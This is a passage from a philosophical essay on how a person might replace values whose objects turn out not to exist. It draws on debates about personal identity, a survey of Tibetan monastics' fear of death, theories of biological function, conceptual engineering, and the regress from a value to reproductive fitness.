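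Johnston named this "the argument from below" in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), and replied that it proves far too much. Suppose that everything consists in the behaviour of particles. A child's pain would then consist in the movement of particles, and no such movement matters in itself. By the same reasoning the pain wouldn't matter, and neither would anything else. Johnston thought we should reason in the opposite direction. The pain matters, so the movements matter derivatively, because they make it up. Likewise, people's concern for themselves, their friends and their families as persons is basic. The facts that make persons up don't have to justify it, whether those are facts about souls or about R.

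If he is right, the woman doesn't need a carrier for her concern for her brother. Her concern was never based on a theory of what he was made of, just as Alice's belief in private property, in Yudkowsky's example, was never based on a theory about atoms. Johnston accepted that she might reasonably treat Left and Right more or less as she treats herself. But he thought fission was an odd case at the edge of a practice and did not show what matters in ordinary lives.

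Parfit answered in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) that his argument applies only where one fact is in effect a redescription of others. Someone could know everything about the movement of particles in a brain without being able to work out that there was pain. But someone who knew all the physical and psychological relations between an earlier and a later person, and understood the word "person", could work out whether they were the same person. The question of identity is then only about how to describe what is already known, and Parfit thought that nothing important could depend on a description.

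The dispute is therefore about whether being the same person is more like being in pain or more like being a heap. Someone who knows the number and arrangement of the grains learns nothing more from hearing them called a heap. In ordinary life the dispute makes little difference, since both philosophers would have the woman go on visiting her brother. Now suppose he develops dementia and forgets their childhood. On Parfit's view, much of what linked him to the boy she grew up with has gone, and one of her reasons for special concern may be weaker. On Johnston's, he is still her brother, and that is reason enough. Many people would side with Johnston here, though perhaps out of loyalty to the siblings' shared past, which doesn't require a view about identity.

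Johnston has since changed his position. In *Surviving Death* (2010) he argued that the special importance people give themselves, as opposed to their concern for persons generally, would require a "superlative self" that nobody has. By 2024 he held that a person's continued existence is a further fact beyond bodily and psychological connections, and that it is rational to care about survival as such. He suggested that people want to exist in the future and to have a life then that is an intelligible and worthy development of their present one. R corresponds only roughly to the second part. Saul of Tarsus's sudden conversion on the road to Damascus may have broken many of his psychological links, but it was still a worthy development of his life. The woman's loss of faith might be another example.

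### No souls, no people

Some philosophers draw a much bleaker conclusion from the loss of the soul. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Hummel (2018) quotes an example from John Perry. You learn that a truck will run someone over tomorrow, and you feel pity. Then you learn that the person is you, and you feel something quite different. According to what philosophers call the extreme claim, nothing justifies this difference if a person's continued existence consists only in other relations. Hummel rejects this claim. He thinks people plan for the future and look forward to it because of the other, more important ways they are related to their future selves.

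Jim Stone, in *Why There Still Are No People*, argues that those relations can't replace identity as what matters in survival. He imagines that a machine must wipe his brain to remove a tumour. If the neurologist then presses button A, the machine restores his mind from a recording it has just made. Button B imposes a personality that the computer generated at random a year ago and that, by an extraordinary coincidence, matches his own exactly. The neurologist is drunk and may press either. Button A leaves him psychologically connected to his earlier self, because his earlier mental states cause the later ones. Button B doesn't, because his "memories" don't come from anything he did. But the machine follows identical instructions and makes identical changes to the same molecules in both cases. Stone thinks it would be irrational to dread button B if A is as good as survival. So if identity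 isn't what matters, connectedness isn't either.

He also rejects Peter Unger's suggestion that what matters is the physical continuity of whatever realises a person's core psychology. His argument then runs as follows.

1. If identity is not what matters in survival, nothing is.
2. If nothing matters in survival, there are no people.
3. If identity just consists in facts about brains, bodies and mental events, it is not what matters.
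4. So either there are no people, or people are something extra to brains, bodies and mental events, which would have to be immaterial souls.

Anyone who believes that science could in principle explain everything that exists will reject souls, and must then accept that there are no people. The step from "nothing matters" to "no people" fits Locke's use of "person" for the thing that is accountable and concerned for its own future, though it looks strange. If nothing is accountable or gives a reason for such concern, then nothing is a person in Locke's sense.

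The argument depends on Parfit's argument from below for its third premise, so Johnston's reply blocks it, since identity could consist in other things and still matter. The button case is also open to doubt. Stone concedes that after button B his recollection of visiting Afghanistan wouldn't be a memory, because the visit didn't cause it, but he thinks it would be just as good as one. The woman might disagree about her recollections of her brother, because she may want them to come from their childhood, not merely to match it.

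Stone also recognises that one could reverse the argument and conclude that, since it is absurd to deny that there are people, there must be souls. This would restore everything the woman has lost, but it would be a poor reason for her to change her mind. She gave up the soul because she came to think it does not exist, and her discomfort at doing without it is not evidence against that.

### Death and the self among Tibetan monastics

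Parfit expected that people who stopped believing in a deep, persisting self would fear death less and care more about others. He noted that Buddhists had long held a similar doctrine of no-self. Buddhist philosophers teach that the illusion of a lasting self underlies the fear of death, so studying their followers is one way to test whether people's concerns change with their beliefs about the world.

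Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them Christian or not religious. They first asked 520 people, 60 of them monastics, how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Every monastic answered 0 for five years. The same people rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had a core self that never changes.

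Nearly 1,600 people then completed a questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concern self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". Thirty Buddhist scholars also answered some of the questions as they thought a good Buddhist should.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Number in fear survey |
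|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 300 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | 200 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | 99 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 300 |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 | 359 |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.33 | 297 |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not asked | 1.53 | 2.23 | 30 |

(The first two scores for Americans are for the whole American sample, since Christians and nonreligious people did not differ on them.)

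The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, but they were by far the most afraid of self-annihilation. Their overall fear of death, which also covers concerns such as the effect on their families and punishment in the hereafter, was no higher than that of most other groups. When asked what reassures them about death, 95% of monastics selected the statement that no self stays the same over time.

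In a further test, participants imagined having a terminal disease and a single dose of medicine that would extend their life by six months. They could take it or give it to a stranger, whose life it would extend by anywhere from a month to more than five years. Of 240 monastics, 72% kept the medicine no matter how much longer it would have let the stranger live, compared with 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of Christians. Most monastics gave the most self-favouring answers possible, so the real difference may be larger.

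The questionnaire may have confused some monastics, because low numbers meant agreement on the fear items but disagreement on the core-self items. Nichols and colleagues reversed the fear scores afterwards, so a monk who missed the change in scale would appear terrified when he had meant to deny any fear. If all the monastics had done this, their true average would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But Nichols and colleagues report no such confusion, and the monastics were also unusually attached to their own lives in the medicine test, which did not use this kind of scale. A lack of belief in an afterlife can't explain the fear either, since the monastics were no less inclined than the other groups to believe in one.

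Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still feel that they persist from day to day, because remembering and anticipating experiences gives everyone this feeling. Even Milarepa, a Tibetan master who would have denied having a self, wrote in his autobiography that grief overwhelmed him when he found his mother's bones. The doctrine may instead weaken the belief that a self continues from one life to the next. Death would then end the only self that still feels real to a monastic, whereas a Hindu or a Christian can expect the soul to go on.

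If that is right, the study is evidence against the simple view that when people revise their beliefs about the world, their concerns follow. It is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because nobody assigned people to monasteries at random. Those who fear annihilation most may be more likely to enter one, and monastics may spend more time thinking about death. The monastics also hadn't gone through anything like the woman's crisis, since they belong to a tradition that denies the self, while she grew up believing in a soul and lost that belief. But earlier experiments that Nichols and colleagues cite found that beliefs about whether the self persists can affect charitable giving and judgements about punishment in the expected direction. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues had earlier studied how growing up in a Buddhist culture affects attitudes to the self and death, and found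 effects that were often significant but not always the expected ones.

The results don't show who is right about what matters, either. Johnston could say that the fear persists because it never rested on a theory of the self, and Parfit could say that it is a mistake people keep making after they know better. Buddhist philosophers have a similar explanation, which distinguishes a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, and that argument can remove, from an innate one that yields only to prolonged meditation. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. The woman should therefore not expect to fear death less just because she now accepts that only R connects her to her future self.

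## Two meanings of "function" and what each says a value is for

The woman listed what she believed her soul did for her. Souls never existed, so no soul made her answerable for anything. But she did care about her soul, and caring about it took her to confession and kept her honest at work. Asking what a lost object did can therefore mean asking what role it had in the old world model, or what effects valuing it had in the real world.

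One can ask what a value is for much as one asks what an organ is for, and philosophers of biology have argued about the second question for more than sixty years. Their standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes sounds. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is its function and making sounds is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most theorists want an account that allows for malfunction and separates functions from lucky side effects, such as noses holding up glasses. They also want functions to explain something, but the two main accounts differ on what. On the etiological account, an organ's function explains why the organ exists. On the causal-role account, it helps to explain what the body can do.

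### Past effects that explain why something exists

Etiology is the study of causes. Larry Wright gave the classic etiological definition in 1973, on which the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions, since animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the pumping happens because the heart is there. Heart sounds meet only the second condition. They result from having a heart, but no animal has a heart because hearts make sounds.

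The first condition may seem to make causes run backwards. Garson (2019), in *The Strangeness of Functions*, illustrates the puzzle with zebras, whose stripes may be there to deter biting flies. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so how could deterring flies be the reason it has them? Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) answered by looking at ancestors. Earlier zebras' stripes deterred flies, which helped those zebras survive and breed, and today's zebras inherited the stripes. On this version, a thing has the function of doing Z if its predecessors did Z and this helps explain why there were further copies of them.

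The thing may never do Z. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, and a heart with a hole in it may pump too little blood to keep the person alive. Pumping is still the damaged heart's function, which is why a doctor can call the heart defective.

Requiring predecessors also deals with an objection that Christopher Boorse raised against Wright in 1976. Suppose a scientist notices a leak in a hose of poisonous gas but passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition releasing gas is its function. On Millikan's version it isn't, because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks. Millikan meant her account to cover words and customs as well as organs, so a value can also have an etiological function if people passed it on partly because of what it did for earlier holders.

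An account that depends on history gives odd results for things without a history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces a creature identical to him, molecule for molecule. The heart of this *Swampman* pumps just as Davidson's does, but it has no predecessors, so on the etiological account pumping isn't its function. It couldn't malfunction either, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, defends an etiological account and accepts this result, which he thinks is less counterintuitive than it seems. Critics also point out that two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey knew what the heart was for. Millikan replied that she was defining a theoretical term for modern biology, not describing what people had always meant by "function".

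Vestigial traits, which have lost the use that once made them spread, raise a different problem. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, but nobody thinks their wings are for flying. In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only the effects that explain why a trait has lasted in recent generations. His proposal suits feathers, which may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. But critics doubt anyone can say which generations count as recent. Capraru thinks no etiological theorist has yet explained how a trait can lose a function if performing that function in the past helped cause the trait to exist.

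Animals don't inherit all their traits. Within one lifetime, a brain can learn a new idea and an immune system can develop antibodies to a new infection. *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes an extension that Garson proposed in 2017 for such cases. Organisms keep some of the traits they develop and lose others. If an effect explains why an organism kept a trait, that effect can be the trait's function, even if no ancestor had the trait. For example, if a child tries several ways of making friends and sticks with the one that works, the function of that habit could be to make friends.

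### Contributions to what a system can do

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that functions explain abilities instead. To explain how an animal gets oxygen to its tissues, a biologist divides the animal into parts and works out what each one contributes. A part has the function of doing Z, relative to some capacity of its system, if it can do Z and a correct analysis explains the system's capacity partly by that ability. The same analysis applies to the pistons of a car.

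This kind of function doesn't depend on history. Swampman's heart has the function of pumping, and since ostriches can't fly, their wings don't have the function of flying. The account also suits palaeontologists, who can study how a fossil animal's parts worked together but can rarely find out which selection pressures shaped them.

The standard objection to this account is that it allows too many functions, because a part's functions depend on which capacity the analyst wants to explain. For delivering oxygen, only the heart's pumping counts. But a body can also show a doctor with a stethoscope that a valve is leaking, and relative to that capacity the heart has the function of making sounds. An analyst could even explain how a body comes to die of a disease, and some of its parts would then have the function of helping to kill it. Some philosophers like this generality, while others think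 it too far from what biologists mean by the word. The account also leaves no room for malfunction. Cummins accepted that a heart with a hole in it, if it can't circulate enough blood, lacks the function of doing so.

Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, among others, think biology needs both accounts, one to explain why traits exist and the other to explain how they work. Someone who wants to replace a value can't simply accept both, because the two accounts may support different replacements.

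### What family honour is for

Suppose a man grows up believing that his family has honour, a quality that runs in its blood. He thinks the whole family, including members not yet born, loses honour when somebody insults a relative or a daughter marries badly, and that only an apology or revenge can restore it. He later comes to believe that there is no such quality, only what people think of his family, which varies from street to street, and he wants to know what honour was for.

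Suppose also that his ancestors kept sheep in hills far from any court. Thieves avoided families that always took revenge, so those families kept their flocks, and their neighbours copied them. The man is an accountant in a city and owns no sheep, but honour still leads his relatives to lend each other money and settle their quarrels before outsiders hear of them.

He also has his own history. When boys teased him at school, he tried crying and making jokes, but they stopped only when he stood up for the family name, so he kept doing that. If someone asked him why he cares about honour, he would mention none of this. He would say that he doesn't want to shame his mother and wants to be worthy of his grandparents, who kept their word even when they lost a lot by it.

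| Way of reading "what honour was for" | Answer | What could fill the role now |
|---|---|---|
| Etiological, over generations | Deterring thieves | Police and insurance, which he already has |
| Etiological, within his own life | Stopping other boys from teasing him | Nothing, since the teasing ended long ago |
| Causal-role, for the family's capacity to stay together | Giving relatives a reason to help each other | Regular dinners and a shared fund for emergencies |
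| Causal-role, for his uncle's capacity to control his nieces | Making disobedience shameful | Nothing that he would want |
| His own reasons | Sparing his mother shame and being worthy of his grandparents | Looking after her and keeping his word |

On the etiological account, he can drop honour today and still preserve everything it was for, even if his relatives then stop helping each other. On this account, his community also has the value for a different reason than he does.

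A defender could reply that only recent history counts. Perhaps the families that kept their sense of honour in the city also stayed close, and close families are better at teaching it to their children. Honour would then have lasted because it holds families together, so on both accounts he should replace it with dinners and a fund. Some philosophers of biology define function in roughly this way, as a part's contribution to a system that in turn keeps the part in existence. The heart, for example, receives some of the oxygen it pumps. But the two accounts' agreement depends on honour having lasted for that reason. If it has lasted mainly because his uncle and men like him found it useful, looking only at recent history leads to an answer he would reject.

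The causal-role account comes closer to what the man needs, but he must first choose which capacity to analyse. Cummins's definition gives him no reason to favour the loans between cousins over the uncle's control of his nieces. He favours the loans because he wants his relatives to help each other, and he knew that before the analysis.

His reasons for valuing honour concern what he takes to be good about it, and they are not a function of either kind. They would be his reasons even if honour had never done anything for anybody. A Swampman copy of him helps show why these reasons matter. The copy would seem to remember the same childhood, would feel the same dismay at learning that honour doesn't exist, and would be just as unsure how to live. On the etiological account, the copy's concern for honour was never for anything, but learning this wouldn't help it decide what to do.

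Still, his own reasons may leave out some of what honour did. He may never have noticed that it kept two of his cousins from bankruptcy, just as nobody at the ancestors' rite may have noticed that the rite kept the family out of court. Asking about functions would reveal these effects, and he could add them to his list in the first step of the recovery procedure. He must then decide for himself which of them he values, since neither account of function settles that.

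Some of what he finds may also make him more suspicious of honour. Perhaps honour has lasted partly because it makes questioning it shameful, so doubters kept quiet while everyone else taught it to their children. On Millikan's account, silencing doubters would then be one of its functions. This would help explain why he has the value, but he would have little reason to look for a carrier for that function.

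### Changing the subject

Philosophers have had a similar argument about concepts. They call trying to assess and improve people's concepts *conceptual engineering*, and many of them think that improving a concept requires knowing its function. This view appeals to them partly because functions seem to answer an old objection that also applies to values.

Suppose the man starts a monthly family dinner and a fund for relatives in trouble, and says that this is what honour means to him now. His uncle might reply that he has dropped honour and taken up something else. In 1963 P. F. Strawson made this kind of complaint about Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace everyday concepts with exact scientific ones. Strawson thought anybody puzzled by the everyday concept would still be puzzled afterwards, because Carnap had only changed the subject. Herman Cappelen later put the worry more generally.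 If a revised concept applies to different things, people who use it are talking about something else, so they haven't improved on what they were talking about before.

Thomasson, in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, replies that people can stay on the same subject if the new concept has the same function as the old one. Her example is the extension of marriage to same-sex couples. If one function of the concept is to mark out close relationships that deserve special legal protection, which in the United States involves some 3,000 obligations and entitlements, then the wider concept does this better than the old one. It therefore improves the concept of marriage without changing the topic. She adds that there may be no deep fact about what counts as the same topic, since people can also settle that according to their purposes.

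Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions worth citing. He argues that we can safely say only that the concept of salmon lets people think about salmon, because they use it in too many ways to say anything more specific. Thomasson answers that a dog uses its mouth for many things, but the mouth still has a biological function. The man has reason to want a better answer than Cappelen's, because if the concept of family honour was only for thinking about family honour, which does not exist, he has nothing to preserve.

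With Thomasson's reply, he can tell his uncle that the dinner and the fund do what honour did, but this is true only if honour's function was to hold the family together. If its function was to deter thieves, a burglar alarm would count as the family's honour more than the dinner does, which is absurd. Thomasson leaves open which account of function to use. She suggests studying a concept as programmers study malware of unknown origin, by finding out what it can do, since what a concept does now may be a clue to why it has lasted.

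Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp chose the etiological account. On Simion's definition (2019), a concept has a function if it had a past effect that benefited its users, and this benefit helps to explain why people have the concept now. The benefit need not be biological. New concepts have no past, so in 2020 Simion and Kelp added *designed functions*, the effects that a concept's inventor intends. Engineering succeeds when people take up the new concept because it has the intended effect. By this standard, the man's dinner succeeds if his relatives still come in ten years because it keeps them close. If they come for his wife's cooking instead, the dinner has a different etiological function from the one he planned, though it might still keep the family close.

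Bueno (2025), in *Conceptual engineering*, argues that relying on etiological functions leaves Simion and Kelp with no specific way of producing new concepts. He proposes refining existing concepts without appealing to functions, and gives examples from mathematics, logic and the sciences. The man might refine his concept of honour in this way, by separating what people think of his family from whether the family deserves that opinion. He could do this without knowing why anyone cared about honour, but he would still have to decide which of the two to care about.

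In *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering*, Riggs (2021) criticizes the whole approach, arguing that neither etiological nor causal-role functions can do most of what conceptual engineers want from them. Suppose that another community has a concept of marriage that plays the same role in people's thinking as ours does, but has kept it for different reasons. Its etiological function differs from that of our concept, but surely both communities are thinking about marriage. Similarly, a couple arguing over whether an emotional affair counts as cheating can't be disagreeing about the concept's function in either technical sense, because neither of them knows what that function is.

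Riggs concludes that people should ask what matters to them in the inquiry at hand, though he accepts that the past can be relevant. A person who promised yesterday to meet someone at noon has a reason to be there, and people may have responsibilities to parents who worked hard to raise them. Similarly, the man may owe his grandparents something for what they did for him, even if honour spread only because it protected sheep.

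Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, agree with much of this criticism but think that a different kind of function can answer Strawson. Someone might revise the concept of free will so that it no longer conflicts with the view that earlier events determine every choice. The revision would be pointless if it lost whatever made people care about free will. But they argue that if the new concept kept that, it shouldn't matter whether it is strictly about something else. So the man could concede the word "honour" to his uncle and insist that he has kept what was important about honour.

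That may not satisfy the uncle, and he may have a point. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, notes that when people want a question answered, a new concept that can't answer it has failed them. Perhaps the uncle wants to know whether his brother's bankruptcy has stained the family's honour. Dinners can't answer that question, because it assumes the quality that turned out not to exist. The man can only explain why he no longer asks it. The answer his uncle wants belongs in the fifth step of the recovery procedure, among the things that have no replacement.

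### Reasons to accept a replacement

Even if the man has stayed on the subject, he still needs a reason to live by the new concept. Queloz calls this the *authority problem*. He first argues that making a concept more precise or consistent doesn't solve it. A philosopher might produce a sharper concept of a person that, unlike the ordinary one, permits infanticide in some situations. Most people would say that the added precision doesn't justify accepting that result. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about someone who needs a bread knife and gets a razor blade because it is sharper.

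A concept's history doesn't solve the problem either. People may no longer want the effect that made the concept spread, or may never have wanted it. A feminist who thinks many concepts spread because they served men will not want to make them serve men better. The same goes for honour if it spread partly because it kept daughters obedient. A concept's causal-role function also gives people no reason to adopt the concept unless they care about the capacity it contributes to.

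Queloz therefore starts from people's present concerns, by which he means their needs, interests, desires and aims. On his definition, a concept has a *concern-relative function* if three things are true:

1. Its users have a certain concern.
2. In favourable circumstances, using the concept has a certain effect.
3. That effect helps to satisfy the concern.

The man might now think in terms of "standing by the family" instead of honour. If he wants his relatives to help each other, and thinking this way makes him better at helping them, he has a reason to adopt the idea, even if he had not noticed the effect before. Concern-relative functions therefore include benefits he would not mention if asked for his reasons, but exclude effects he doesn't care about. An idea can also have such a function before anybody has used it, which helps someone whose old value has no obvious successor.

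A man can learn from the definition what the idea is good for without having to think about that whenever he uses it. When he stands by his cousin, he is thinking about the cousin. Queloz argues that many concepts serve people's concerns only because they lead people to value things for their own sake, and that treating a concept as a tool is different from treating its object as a tool.

Some concerns are suspect. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society who wants others to see him as a "real man". The concept helps keep him safe, so he has some reason to go along with it, though it also frustrates much that he cares about. Similarly, the accountant's niece may care about honour chiefly because her relatives would otherwise shun her. Queloz therefore counts only the concerns that people would endorse on reflection, and he allows stronger concerns to outweigh the reasons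 that weaker ones provide. His more recent book, *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), applies the same approach to needs, and asks which concepts people need now instead of which would be best absolutely. A person in an ontological crisis plainly has a need for concepts of this kind.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that people may keep a bad concern even after reflection. They imagine a community that has decisive reasons to let same-sex couples marry, with a minority whose concerns the change would not serve. Nobody could persuade the minority by appealing to its own concerns, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp see no reason why this should stop the community from revising the concept of marriage. They therefore propose *normative functions*. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if using it produces that effect in the relevant circumstances and this gives people a good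 reason to use the concept. The reason must be real, whether or not everyone can recognise it. If people have reasons to do only what serves their own motives, concern-relative and normative functions coincide, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp reject that view of reasons.

Others in the debate are less hopeful that any definition will help. Concepts have good, harmful and trivial functions, and no technical definition reliably separates them. We might as well count anything people use a concept for as its function, and we would then have to judge each use on its merits.

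The dispute matters to the accountant if he finds, on reflection, that he still enjoys looking down on families without honour. On Queloz's account, anything that feeds this contempt serves one of his concerns, and he has to weigh that concern against his others. If Köhler and Veluwenkamp are right, he should ask whether the contempt is any good, and presumably drop it. They also point out that a concept's main function isn't the only thing to consider, just as a knife should cut well but shouldn't be toxic. A family council that made his nieces answer to his uncle might hold the family together better than dinners would, but it would be unfair to the nieces.

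Their advice requires him to know something about good reasons already. That isn't hard for him, since he never thought that bullying a niece was wrong for any reason to do with blood. Demski's harder case was the person who wouldn't know what to do with himself without the ancestors' ghosts. If all his ideas of good and bad came from them, telling him to keep whatever was really worth keeping wouldn't help him much. He would do better to start with his present concerns, even though the ghosts had shaped many of them.

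## Why tracing a value to its origin leads to reproductive fitness, and where to stop

The accountant traced his concern for honour back to ancestors who used it to keep thieves away from their sheep, but he could have gone further back. The sheep fed those ancestors, the food kept them alive, and staying alive let them have children. If he wants to preserve whatever honour was for, he needs a reason to stop at the sheep. Without one he faces a regress, which applies to any value:

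1. If the object of a value doesn't exist, the agent should replace the value with what it was for.
2. What a value was for is its etiological function, the past effect that explains why people have it.
3. That effect was itself for something, so the agent should replace it in the same way, and carry on until the chain ends.
4. Every such chain ends at inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives.
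5. So the agent should replace the value with inclusive genetic fitness.

Almost nobody wants inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake. If a method for saving what an agent cared about leads to something the agent doesn't care about at all, the method has gone wrong.

The third premise looks like the easiest to give up. The man set out to replace honour because it doesn't exist, but sheep do exist, so he has no similar reason to replace them. Giving up the premise doesn't remove the problem, though, because even a single step can go all the way to fitness. Deterring flies, staying healthy and leaving more young may all help to explain why zebras have stripes, so any of these could be what the second premise calls "the past effect".

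The fourth premise is too strong, since people also get values from teachers, fashions and accidents. But weakening it doesn't help much. If a value spread only because it was easy to teach, tracing it to its origin leads to its own popularity, which is no more worth preserving than fitness.

### From cake to gene copies

Imagine a baker who loves sweet things, has one child and uses contraception. The usual explanation for her taste is that her ancestors got calories from sugary food in autumn, stored them as fat, survived the winter and had children the following year.

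If her love of cake is really for calories, a glass of cooking oil would do as well, and an artificially sweetened cake would give her less of what she values. If it is for survival, she should usually refuse cake, since she is in more danger from eating too much than from starving. If it is for gene copies, she should stop using contraception, and her own survival matters only while it adds to the number of copies.

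Maximizing the total can also require the baker to act against her own wishes. Biologists measure relatedness by the chance that two relatives share a given variant of a gene, which is 1/2 for a parent and child and 1/4 for an aunt and niece. Suppose she can either have a second child or spend the same time and money helping her sister have three more children than she otherwise would. The second child adds 1/2 and the three nieces add 3/4. By this measure she should help her sister, however much she would like another child.

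Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes creatures who would follow this advice. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat sweets only when this helped them reproduce. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, and would kill themselves once they themselves became a net drain on the family's resources.

The advice fails long before it leads to gene copies. A baker who accepts cooking oil instead of cake has already lost the taste of cake.

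### Why selection built so many desires

Natural selection favours a gene only according to how many copies it leaves, so it may seem strange that selection didn't produce creatures who care only about fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such creatures are possible in principle. They wouldn't need to feel hungry, because knowing that those who starve leave no descendants would be enough to make them eat.

His explanation is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. No early animal could work out that eating fatty food now would get its young through the winter, but an animal that found fat rewarding would eat it anyway. Selection favoured brains that found many things rewarding, such as food, sex and allies, because these tended to accompany reproduction. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability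 to get more of what they already liked.

Selection modifies existing animals, so it could not easily replace all these rewards with the single goal of inclusive fitness. That goal would also have been of little use to anyone who didn't know the biology. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists took longer still to understand what contributes to it. People therefore ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". They want sex and chocolate whether or not these still lead to descendants.

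The question "What is this desire for?" can be about the process that produced the desire or about the agent who has it. Selection has no purposes in the ordinary sense. When biologists say it "aims" at fitness, they mean that the surviving variants are the ones that left the most copies. An agent's purposes are the things it wants, plans for and would be sorry to miss.

An agent's purposes can differ from the purposes it was selected for, even when someone does the selecting deliberately. Suppose a hunter who wants ducks for dinner breeds only from dogs that bring back the ducks he shoots, and after many generations his dogs love to fetch. A dog that spends all afternoon fetching a tennis ball isn't making a mistake about its own purposes, and if the hunter becomes a vegetarian, the dog has as much reason to enjoy fetching as before. The baker isn't making a mistake when she uses contraception,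 either. Functional recovery tries to save something for the agent, so it should look for the agent's purposes.

### Rules for stopping

One could stop at the ends the agent has in mind when she acts. This rules out fitness for nearly everyone, but it can mean stopping too soon. When the woman who lost her faith asks what her prayers were for, the first end she finds is the good of her soul, which doesn't exist.

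Limiting the rule to ends that exist would get her past the soul, but the rule could still miss something important. Suppose a widower and his neighbour climb a hill every Sunday to leave bread for a spirit, and the widower thinks only of the spirit. When he stops believing in it, he stays at home, becomes lonely, and realises for the first time that the walks gave him company. Company is the main thing he should recover, though he never had it in mind.

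One rule is to stop at ends that the agent would endorse on reflection, as Queloz does with people's concerns. This works for the widower, who would endorse his wish for company as soon as someone pointed it out. But agents can endorse terrible things. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street imagines that humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own and whose females soon accept the killers as mates. A man of this kind might feel that he ought to kill another man's baby. Reflection might not change his mind, because people can only test some of their values against others, and his other values would have a similar origin. If he had believed that the sun demanded these killings and then stopped believing it, under this rule he should look for another reason to continue them.

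The rule doesn't always exclude fitness. Yudkowsky mentions the novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, in which the members of an intelligent species are gradually turning into true fitness maximisers and might well endorse that goal.

A defender could reply that functional recovery is meant only to preserve what agents care about, and that the lion-like man does care about killing. This seems right, and it makes reflection a better guide than what the agent happens to have in mind. It also means that someone who follows the rule successfully may still have good reason to change.

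A rule that looks more objective is to stop at the effects that reinforced the value within the agent's own life. Garson's idea that learned habits can have their own functions suggests this rule, and it works well for the baker, who learned to like cake because it tasted good, not because she saw its effect on her descendants. But the psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) describes a student who takes a subject because it pleases his parents or comes at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in it for life. By this rule, the end his love of the subject served was a convenient timetable, so any other course at the same hour could replace it.

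Answering that the subject itself has rewarded him ever since would give the right result, but only by ignoring why he started. He would learn only that he likes the subject for what he likes about it.

### Means that become ends

The student first valued his subject as a means and then came to value it as an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill described the same change in the love of money. Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want other things for their own sake. He thought money would be no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles if it couldn't buy anything. But people associate money with what it buys and come to want it for itself. A miser's desire to have money may even grow as his desire to spend it fades.

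Mill thought the love of virtue develops in the same way. People first want virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and some then come to love it for itself. He approved of this, even when a particular virtuous act does no good, because people who love virtue for itself are a blessing to everyone around them. He approved of the love of money only up to the point where it does more harm than good.

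Mill described money and virtue as having become "part of" happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objected that actual coins cannot be part of a pleasant feeling, and that Mill had broken down the distinction between means and ends on which his own theory depended. This is a serious objection to the claim that only happiness is desirable. It doesn't affect Mill's observation that people come to desire such things for their own sake, which is all that matters here. Moore relied on Mill's admission of this when he accused Mill of contradicting himself.

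Allport turned a similar observation into a general theory of *functional autonomy*. He was arguing against psychologists who explained all adult motives by a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, traced a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's devotion to the same parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought the remaining connection was "historical, not functional", much as a tree grows from a seed that no longer nourishes it.

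A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A woman may at first look after her unwanted baby son only because she fears what the neighbours will say, yet decades later stand by him although he is a criminal and the neighbours criticise her for it.

The woman who lost her faith may have changed in the same way. She began visiting her tiresome brother for the good of her soul. If she has since come to care about him, concern for her soul explains why she started visiting but not why she visits now, and she doesn't need to find another purpose for the visits.

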